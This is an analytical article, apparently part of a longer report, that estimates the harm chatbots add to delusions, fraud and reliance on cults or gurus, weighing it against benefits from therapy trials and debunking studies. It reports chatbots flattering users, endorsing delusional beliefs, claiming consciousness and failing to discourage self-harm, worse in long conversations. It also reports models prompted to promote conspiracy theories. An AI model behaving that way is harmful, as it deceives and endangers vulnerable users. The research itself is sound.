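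Researchers could separate the effect of long hours and lost sleep from the effect of what the chatbot says by changing one and keeping the other the same. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that chatbots prompt heavy users to take breaks and encourage them to sleep. If a company gave these prompts to a random half of its night-time users and left the chatbot's replies unchanged, fewer signs of psychosis in that half would suggest that long hours or lost sleep are a cause. A trial that made the replies less agreeable without shortening the sessions would test the effect of what the chatbot says.

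Very long conversations are rare even among people who come to harm. The 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues exchanged 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 82 each, but the median was only 14, so a minority of very long conversations accounted for most of the messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express romantic interest.

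Long conversations may also be riskier per message. *DelusionEval* replayed real conversations to newer chatbots and varied how much of the earlier exchange they could see. With 350 more messages visible, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often such content had appeared earlier in the conversation.

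Human listeners, by contrast, tend to lose patience. The risk per hour, r, may therefore rise over time with a chatbot and fall with a friend. If so, 15-minute trials would underestimate the chatbot's effect in long sessions. But the replayed conversations came from people who had already reported harm, and the test measured only the chatbot's next reply, so it can't show how much faster a person's beliefs would change.

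Price also used to limit exposure, since few people could afford to talk to a psychic for five hours a night. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in 18 was paying. But losing money is one of the main harms of psychics, gurus and expensive courses. Someone who moves from a psychic to a free chatbot may talk for much longer and lose much less money, and an estimate of the severity ratio should count both changes.

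Finally, a conversation with a chatbot usually includes no one else who could object. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, told Gavin in *AI and psychosis* that other people in chatrooms and social media groups may push back on far-fetched claims, whereas chatbots tend to agree. Such pushback is probably more common in a general chatroom than in a forum where everyone shares the belief. Taylor had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered. He was most concerned about lonely young people who don't tell anyone what they discuss with chatbots.

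### Young people who tell nobody

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how common such secrecy is. It reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which would be 8.2 million people nationally. Of the respondents who had done so, 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend and 16% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult.

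The 63% is probably too high an estimate of how often nobody steps in. McBain and colleagues asked whether people had mentioned using a chatbot. A girl who never mentions ChatGPT may still tell her sister that she feels watched, and her sister can object to the idea without knowing where it came from. The survey also has no human comparison, so we don't know how many teenagers tell their parents about advice from an online forum.

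Most use was occasional. Among those who had asked for such advice, 43% did so at least monthly and about 6% daily or almost daily. Six per cent of 8.2 million is nearly half a million people, but the figure probably comes from only about a dozen respondents. About 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though McBain and colleagues note that flattery could partly explain this.

Use is also growing quickly. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), an earlier survey by the same team, found a share of 13% in February and March 2025. The later survey found 19%, though some of the rise may come from a slight change in wording.

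Far fewer young people in England reported such use. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found that 2.7% of pupils surveyed between February and May 2025 had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Their survey listed AI among other kinds of support, such as helplines and doctors, so a pupil who had once complained to ChatGPT about an exam might not have counted it. Surveys of adults also vary, and *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites figures from 24% to 47%.

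In the English survey, 610 of the 662 pupils who had used AI for support had also turned to someone or something else, and nearly half had used formal services such as a doctor. Only 52 had used AI alone, or about one in 460 of everyone surveyed. This counts against the idea that chatbots usually replace human help. But the survey can't show whether anyone else was available when a pupil turned to AI. A pupil who saw a counsellor in October and talked only to ChatGPT every night in March would count as having other support.

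The 52 may have had no person to turn to instead. In that case, AI added the chatbot's whole effect, good or bad, because there is no human influence to subtract. Some of them probably benefited. Among American adolescents with a major depressive episode, 40% received no mental health care in the past year, and a chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor could help such a person a great deal. The same person would also have fewer people around to contradict a chatbot that encouraged a delusion. The English pupils who used AI for support were more likely than others to be lonely, to have harmed themselves and to have symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the benefits and harms may both be concentrated in the same group.

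### One update, millions of conversations

One AI model holds a huge number of conversations, so a fault in it can affect many of them at once. Cults are more separate. If a leader in Oregon becomes violent, members of a group in Norway are no worse off. OpenAI says that people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. The company's excessively flattering update in April 2025 affected more people than a change in any guru's message could have in the same week.

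This doesn't necessarily raise the average amount of harm. Suppose there are 1,000 independent groups, and each has a 1% chance in any year of turning abusive and seriously harming ten people. Together they harm 100 people a year on average, and usually between 40 and 160. Now suppose that one chatbot has a 1% chance in any year of a fault that harms 10,000 people. The average is also 100 a year, but nobody is harmed in 99 years out of 100, and 10,000 people are harmed in the other. A researcher who studied the chatbot for five years without a fault would probably conclude that it was safe.

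The damage from a shared fault depends heavily on how long it lasts. If chatbots caused one new delusion per million users a week and an update raised this by half, there would be 400 extra cases a week among 800 million users. That would total about 230 extra cases if the company withdrew the update after four days, but about 21,000 if nobody noticed for a year. Users notice a sudden, irritating change within days, but a model that slowly encourages attachment may please them, so its faults could last much longer.

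OpenAI can replace a model for most of its users within weeks, so a correction can reach as many people as a fault did. Anyone who wanted to make thousands of cults less manipulative would have to deal with them one at a time. In the replayed conversations of *DelusionEval*, 50% of GPT-4o's replies contained delusional content, compared with 16% for the later GPT-5.4. If real conversations changed to the same degree, the improvement would be unlike anything a campaign against cults has achieved. However, the figure for the older GPT-4 Turbo was 32%, so replacing it with GPT-4o had made matters worse for everyone at once.

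Corrections reach fewer people than these figures suggest. Users who dislike a more sceptical chatbot can switch to another, such as a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 that produced delusional content in 70% of its replies in the same test. The users most attached to the old behaviour have the most reason to switch, so a correction that reaches 95% of users could miss many of those it was meant to protect. It may also come too late for someone who has already had a delusion, such as Ms. A, who relapsed while using GPT-5.

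## Combining the parts into an estimate

The working formula, M = N × h × (s − d) − B, has five inputs, and for most harms nobody has measured more than one or two of them. The formula is still useful because it shows which guesses an answer depends on. An analyst should label each input as measured (counted directly), inferred (worked out from a count of something else) or assumed.

### Delusions among 100 million users

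This estimate covers 100 million chatbot users over one year. Based on a survey of blog readers, Scott Alexander estimated the yearly risk of an AI-linked delusion, h, at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on how strictly a case is defined. These are rates per acquaintance, so the rate per user would be higher if many acquaintances never used a chatbot.

The displacement share d might be 0.95, in which case chatbots add one case to every 19 that would have happened anyway, or 0.5, in which case they double the number. The severity ratio s might be anywhere from 1 to 1.5. With prevented harm (B) set aside, the extremes are:

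Lowest: 100,000,000 × 0.00001 × (1 − 0.95) = 50 case-equivalents a year

Highest: 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 10,000 case-equivalents a year

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest. We can find which input contributes most to the gap by setting all of them to mid-range values, which gives 3,000 × (1.2 − 0.75) = 1,350 case-equivalents, and then changing one at a time.

| Input | Status | Middle value | Range | Added harm across the range |
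|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | Assumed | 100 million | Fixed | 1,350 |
| Yearly risk (h) | Inferred | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 450 to 4,500 |
| Severity ratio (s) | Assumed | 1.2 | 1 to 1.5 | 750 to 2,250 |
| Displacement share (d) | Assumed | 0.75 | 0.95 to 0.5 | 750 to 2,100 |

The risk h matters most, mainly because its range is so wide. How much d matters depends on s. If AI-linked cases are no worse than others, lowering d from 0.95 to 0.5 raises the added harm tenfold, from 150 to 1,500. If they are 50% worse, the same change less than doubles it, from 1,650 to 3,000.

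The estimate reaches either extreme only if every input is off in the same direction. If the three uncertain inputs varied independently, and all values in their ranges were equally likely (on a logarithmic scale for h), 90% of results would fall between about 400 and 5,400.

But h and d probably rise together. A loose definition of a case includes many people who were already ill, so a larger share of those cases would have happened anyway. Alexander's strict count leaves out everyone with a known risk factor, so its displacement share should be lower. If s is 1, pairing the strict rate with a d of 0.5 gives 1,000 × (1 − 0.5) = 500 case-equivalents, and pairing the loose rate with a d of 0.95 gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.95), which is also 500. Two analysts could therefore disagree tenfold about the number of cases and still agree about the added harm. If s is 1.5, however, their estimates are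 1,000 and 5,500, so in this comparison whether they agree about the added harm depends on severity, which researchers have studied least.

National health records could test the top of the range. Its 10,000 case-equivalents include 5,000 new cases, or 5 per 100,000 users. If all of them reached a doctor, recorded first episodes of psychosis would rise by about 20%. The bottom of the range implies 50 new cases among 100 million people, too few for any register to detect. Even that figure is not a true minimum, because the chosen inputs exclude any benefit. If AI-linked cases were slightly milder than others (s = 0.9) and d were 0.95, chatbots would reduce the total harm even with B left out.

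### Fraud in dollars

Fraud losses come in dollars, so the average loss is already part of the total. If L is the money lost in AI-linked fraud, the formula becomes:

added loss = L × (1 − d ÷ s)

The FBI's figure for L is $893 million in 2025, measured only from complaints that mention AI. If criminals would have stolen between 50% and 90% of the money anyway, and AI-linked frauds are no larger than others (s = 1), the added loss is between $89 million and $447 million.

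Correcting reported losses for victims who never complain requires assuming a multiplier. A range of 1 to 3 is more reasonable than the seven implied by the 14% reporting rate. Seven is probably too high because people with large losses are more likely to report them.

| Share criminals would have stolen anyway (assumed) | Reported losses (measured) | Losses tripled for under-reporting (assumed) |
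|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $89 million | $268 million |
| 50% | $447 million | $1.3 billion |
| None | $893 million | $2.7 billion |

With both assumed ranges, AI added between $89 million and $1.3 billion to American fraud losses in 2025. Its share of all fraud losses varies less, from about 0.4% to 2.1%, because tripling the AI-linked losses also triples the total. This assumes that victims of AI-linked fraud report it as often as other fraud victims do.

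A small error in s can matter more than the range suggests. AI-labelled investment frauds were about 1.2 times the average size. If that ratio held across all categories and were due to AI, the added loss at a d of 0.9 would be $223 million instead of $89 million.

The range for reported losses implies that AI raised criminals' takings by between 0.4% and 2.2%. If AI instead raised them by 10%, it added $1.9 billion to reported losses alone ($20.9 billion × 0.1 ÷ 1.1). Nobody has measured that 10% either, but if it is roughly right, the estimate based on the FBI's label is too low. Both methods leave out the money that AI saves by blocking fraudulent messages.

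### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Setting B to zero is convenient but probably wrong. Some of the best evidence that AI can prevent harm comes from experiments with people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then had an OpenAI GPT model argue against it. In an experiment with 903 people, average belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who had started out thinking the theory more likely true than false, 23.1% ended up thinking the opposite, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

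In a second experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Neither telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds nor halving the length of its replies made a clear difference. Forbidding it to use facts or reasoned argument cut the reduction from 10.9 points to 3.8. The researchers suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they had the same evidence. But an estimate of B depends on whether a believer would have met someone with that evidence.

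The effect can last. *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes two earlier experiments with 2,190 Americans in which a similar conversation reduced belief by about 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, according to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which reports those experiments.

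In all these experiments, researchers had told the AI to disagree. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue either for it or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted the AI more when it promoted the theory. Debunking produced more of the very large changes, though, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. So the same ability could add to B or to the harm, and everyday chatbots agree with their users more readily than the debunking versions did.

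Estimating prevented harm from a change of belief takes two further assumptions. The first is that one conspiracy believer in 1,000 comes to serious harm each year, and the second is that debunking prevents harm in proportion to the extra 21.6% of people who change sides. A million debunking conversations would then prevent 216 cases. The second assumption is shakier, because the people who come to serious harm are presumably among the hardest to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did find that belief fell by 8 points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, but participants did not have to be psychotic, and a delusion is by definition harder to shift.

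### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots are meant to prevent harm, and their trials measure symptoms directly. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison treatments did, but had no detectable effect on anxiety.

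The comparison groups are the most relevant part for anyone estimating what AI adds.

| Compared with | Trials | Participants | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book or e-book | 5 | 312 | −0.53 |
| A waiting list | 3 | 814 | −0.19 |
| Usual care | 2 | 175 | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Chatbots probably don't have a bigger advantage over a self-help book than over nothing at all. The trials with books more likely gave that result because they were small, with 41 to 84 people each, and small trials tend to be published when their results are striking. The largest trial, in Malawi, found an effect of only −0.07. Yuan, Dong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low and calculate that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. Eight of the ten chatbots selected prewritten replies, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT.

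In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) had 147 adults talk to ChatGPT about their problems, use a purpose-built therapy app or do neither for three weeks. On one questionnaire, depression fell by 0.44 standard deviations more with ChatGPT, and 0.47 more with the app, than with neither. Neither showed a clear effect on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and well-being. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and therefore many of the people most at risk of delusions.

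*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports a much larger trial with more impressive results. In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. At the end, anxiety was about 2 points lower in the AI group than in either of the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 21. ConsultantLive reports that, among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9% of those in the AI group recovered, compared with 14.4% of those in group therapy and 9.8% of those on the waiting list.

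In those figures, group therapy also barely improved on waiting, at least for anxiety, so the AI beat an unusually weak human alternative. The students rated their own symptoms, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News in *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Unlike users of a general chatbot, the students also had a human support team available day and night, which, according to EurekAlert!, the system alerted when a student seemed to be at risk.

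An earlier trial found that a chatbot called Therabot reduced depression, anxiety and symptoms of disordered eating more than a waiting list did (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). It is unclear whether such gains last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review that found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety after three months. However, the Israeli students who remained in their study still showed a detectable improvement at that point.

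Even a modest benefit could outweigh the estimated harm from delusions, depending on how one weighs the two. Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million users have clinical anxiety, and that 10% of them, or 100,000 people, recover only because of chatbots. If each recovery counts for a hundredth as much as an average delusion, B is 1,000, which cancels most of the middle estimate of 1,350. If each counts for a tenth as much, B is 10,000, which cancels even the highest estimate. No trial can determine that weight, and the people who recover from anxiety are mostly not the people who become deluded.

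### Whether advice from AI makes people feel better

Most people who turn to a chatbot for self-help want advice about work, health or relationships. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts preferred advice from language models to the most popular replies on Reddit, and rated it warmer and more effective. But they were judging only the text, and good advice may not improve anyone's life.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, at similar rates whether the stakes were high or low. Yet their well-being was no better than that of people who had discussed hobbies, and immediately after the conversation it had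 been slightly worse.

People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so the difference may come from the kind of person who acts on suggestions. A company that surveyed only its satisfied advice-takers would overstate B.

The trial also helps avoid overstating harm. In each group, roughly 6–8% of people developed clinical levels of depression or anxiety, or got clearly worse, by the follow-up. Without the hobby group, an analyst might have counted about 70,000 people harmed by AI advice for every million who sought it. Comparing the groups shows no sign that the advice caused net harm. However, the hobby group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

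B could even be negative for some outcomes. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and two weeks after the trial they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Loneliness fell most among people who had had their accounts longest, regardless of daily use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that a month of routine conversations can shift people towards AI when they want emotional support, so people who benefit today may get less help from friends later.

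### A chatbot instead of a book, coach or course

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for help instead of buying a book, hiring a coach or taking a course. Let g be the share of them whom that alternative would have harmed. It would have harmed N × g people, and N × h × d of them still come to harm with the chatbot, so the switch prevents N × g − N × h × d cases. Entering this as B simplifies the formula:

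M = N × (h × s − g)

The displacement share cancels out. When people swap one source of advice for another, we don't need to know which of them would have been harmed anyway. Total harm falls whenever the chatbot's risk (h) multiplied by its severity (s) is less than the risk from the source it replaced (g), or h × s < g.

| What the chatbot replaces | g | h | s | Change in cases per million people |
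|---|---|---|---|---|
| A course with an aggressive leader | 2% | 1% | 1 | −10,000 |
| The same course, but the chatbot's cases are 2.5 times as bad | 2% | 1% | 2.5 | +5,000 |
| A mostly harmless book | 0.5% | 1% | 1 | +5,000 |
| Nothing, for people of whom 1% would have got worse alone | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 |

Every number in the table is an assumption. The Stanford encounter groups harmed about 8% of their members, but they were unusually confrontational, and no trial gives a rate for ordinary books or coaches. The closest evidence for h comes from Luettgau and colleagues' study, in which 22 of 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply if the researchers had not filtered such replies out. Most people who read a bad reply come to no harm, so 1% is probably too high for one conversation. But someone who asks for advice every night has many more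 chances to receive a bad reply.

The calculation also assumes that people switch to the chatbot rather than add it to what they already use. Most of the English pupils who had used AI for mental health support had also used something else. Someone who keeps paying a guru while using a chatbot faces both risks, so the chatbot prevents no harm. If only a fifth of the million people in the first row gave up the course, their switch would prevent 2,000 case-equivalents, but the chatbot could cause up to 8,000 additional cases among the other 800,000. Total harm would then rise by up to 6,000 case-equivalents.

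The result also depends on the unit used to measure harm. A chatbot may save someone the price of a course but deprive her of the company of other people, which for some members is the main benefit of a self-help group.

### Cult joiners and AI-linked cases

About one American in 3,000 joins a cult each year, by the rough calculation from older surveys. The estimates of h for chatbots run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The cult rate is three to 33 times as high, but this doesn't show that cults are that much more dangerous, because it counts people exposed to a risk, while h counts people who have already developed a delusion. Many who join a cult leave within two years without serious harm. The closest equivalent of joining would be something like starting to confide in a chatbot every day, which millions of people do.

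The rates are much closer if we count only the joiners who come to serious harm. If 5% to 50% of them do, an illustrative range, cults seriously harm between one in 60,000 and one in 6,000 Americans each year. This range overlaps with most of the range for AI-linked delusions. But the cases still differ in length and kind. A member may spend six years in a group and lose all her savings, while a patient may recover from a delusion in a week. The denominators also differ, because the cult rate covers all Americans and h covers chatbot users.

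The harm AI adds is the difference in manipulation harm between a world with chatbots and one without them. Cults exist in both worlds, so their harm counts only to the extent that chatbots change it, for example by keeping a lonely student away from a recruiter or by making her more receptive to one. Subtracting the cult figure from the chatbot figure would therefore not give the harm AI adds, even if both were measured in a common unit such as days in hospital.

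### Checking someone else's estimate

Six faults account for many misleading claims about harm from chatbots, in both directions.

1. Cases without a denominator. Three hundred cases would be 1 in 100 users of an app with 30,000 users, but about 1 in 3 million users of a chatbot with a billion. Ask how many people used the product, over what period, and how anyone would have noticed a case.

2. Conversations counted as people. The 19 users whose chat logs showed delusional spirals had about 250 conversations each. At that rate, a million worrying conversations could come from only 4,000 people. Ask for the number of separate users.

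3. A baseline that moves with each release. A developer may truthfully report that a new model is no worse than the last one, which leaves open how much harm the last one added. Ask for a comparison with a world without chatbots, or at least with one fixed earlier model. Trial results can go out of date in a similar way, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one particular configuration of an AI system, not about AI in general.

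4. Displaced harm treated as harmless. Ask for the severity of the cases as well as the share that would have happened without AI.

5. Benefits left out, or counted too generously. An estimate with no figure for B should say that it covers harm only. If it does include benefits, ask what the chatbot was compared with, because a waiting list is easier to beat than a good therapist, and whether the people who benefited are the same people who were at risk.

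6. One figure without a range. The middle estimate for delusions, 1,350 case-equivalents, looks precise, but defensible inputs also give 50 or 10,000. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty intervals and sensitivity analyses with any comparison of risks. Ask which inputs somebody measured, and how far the answer moves when the least certain one changes.
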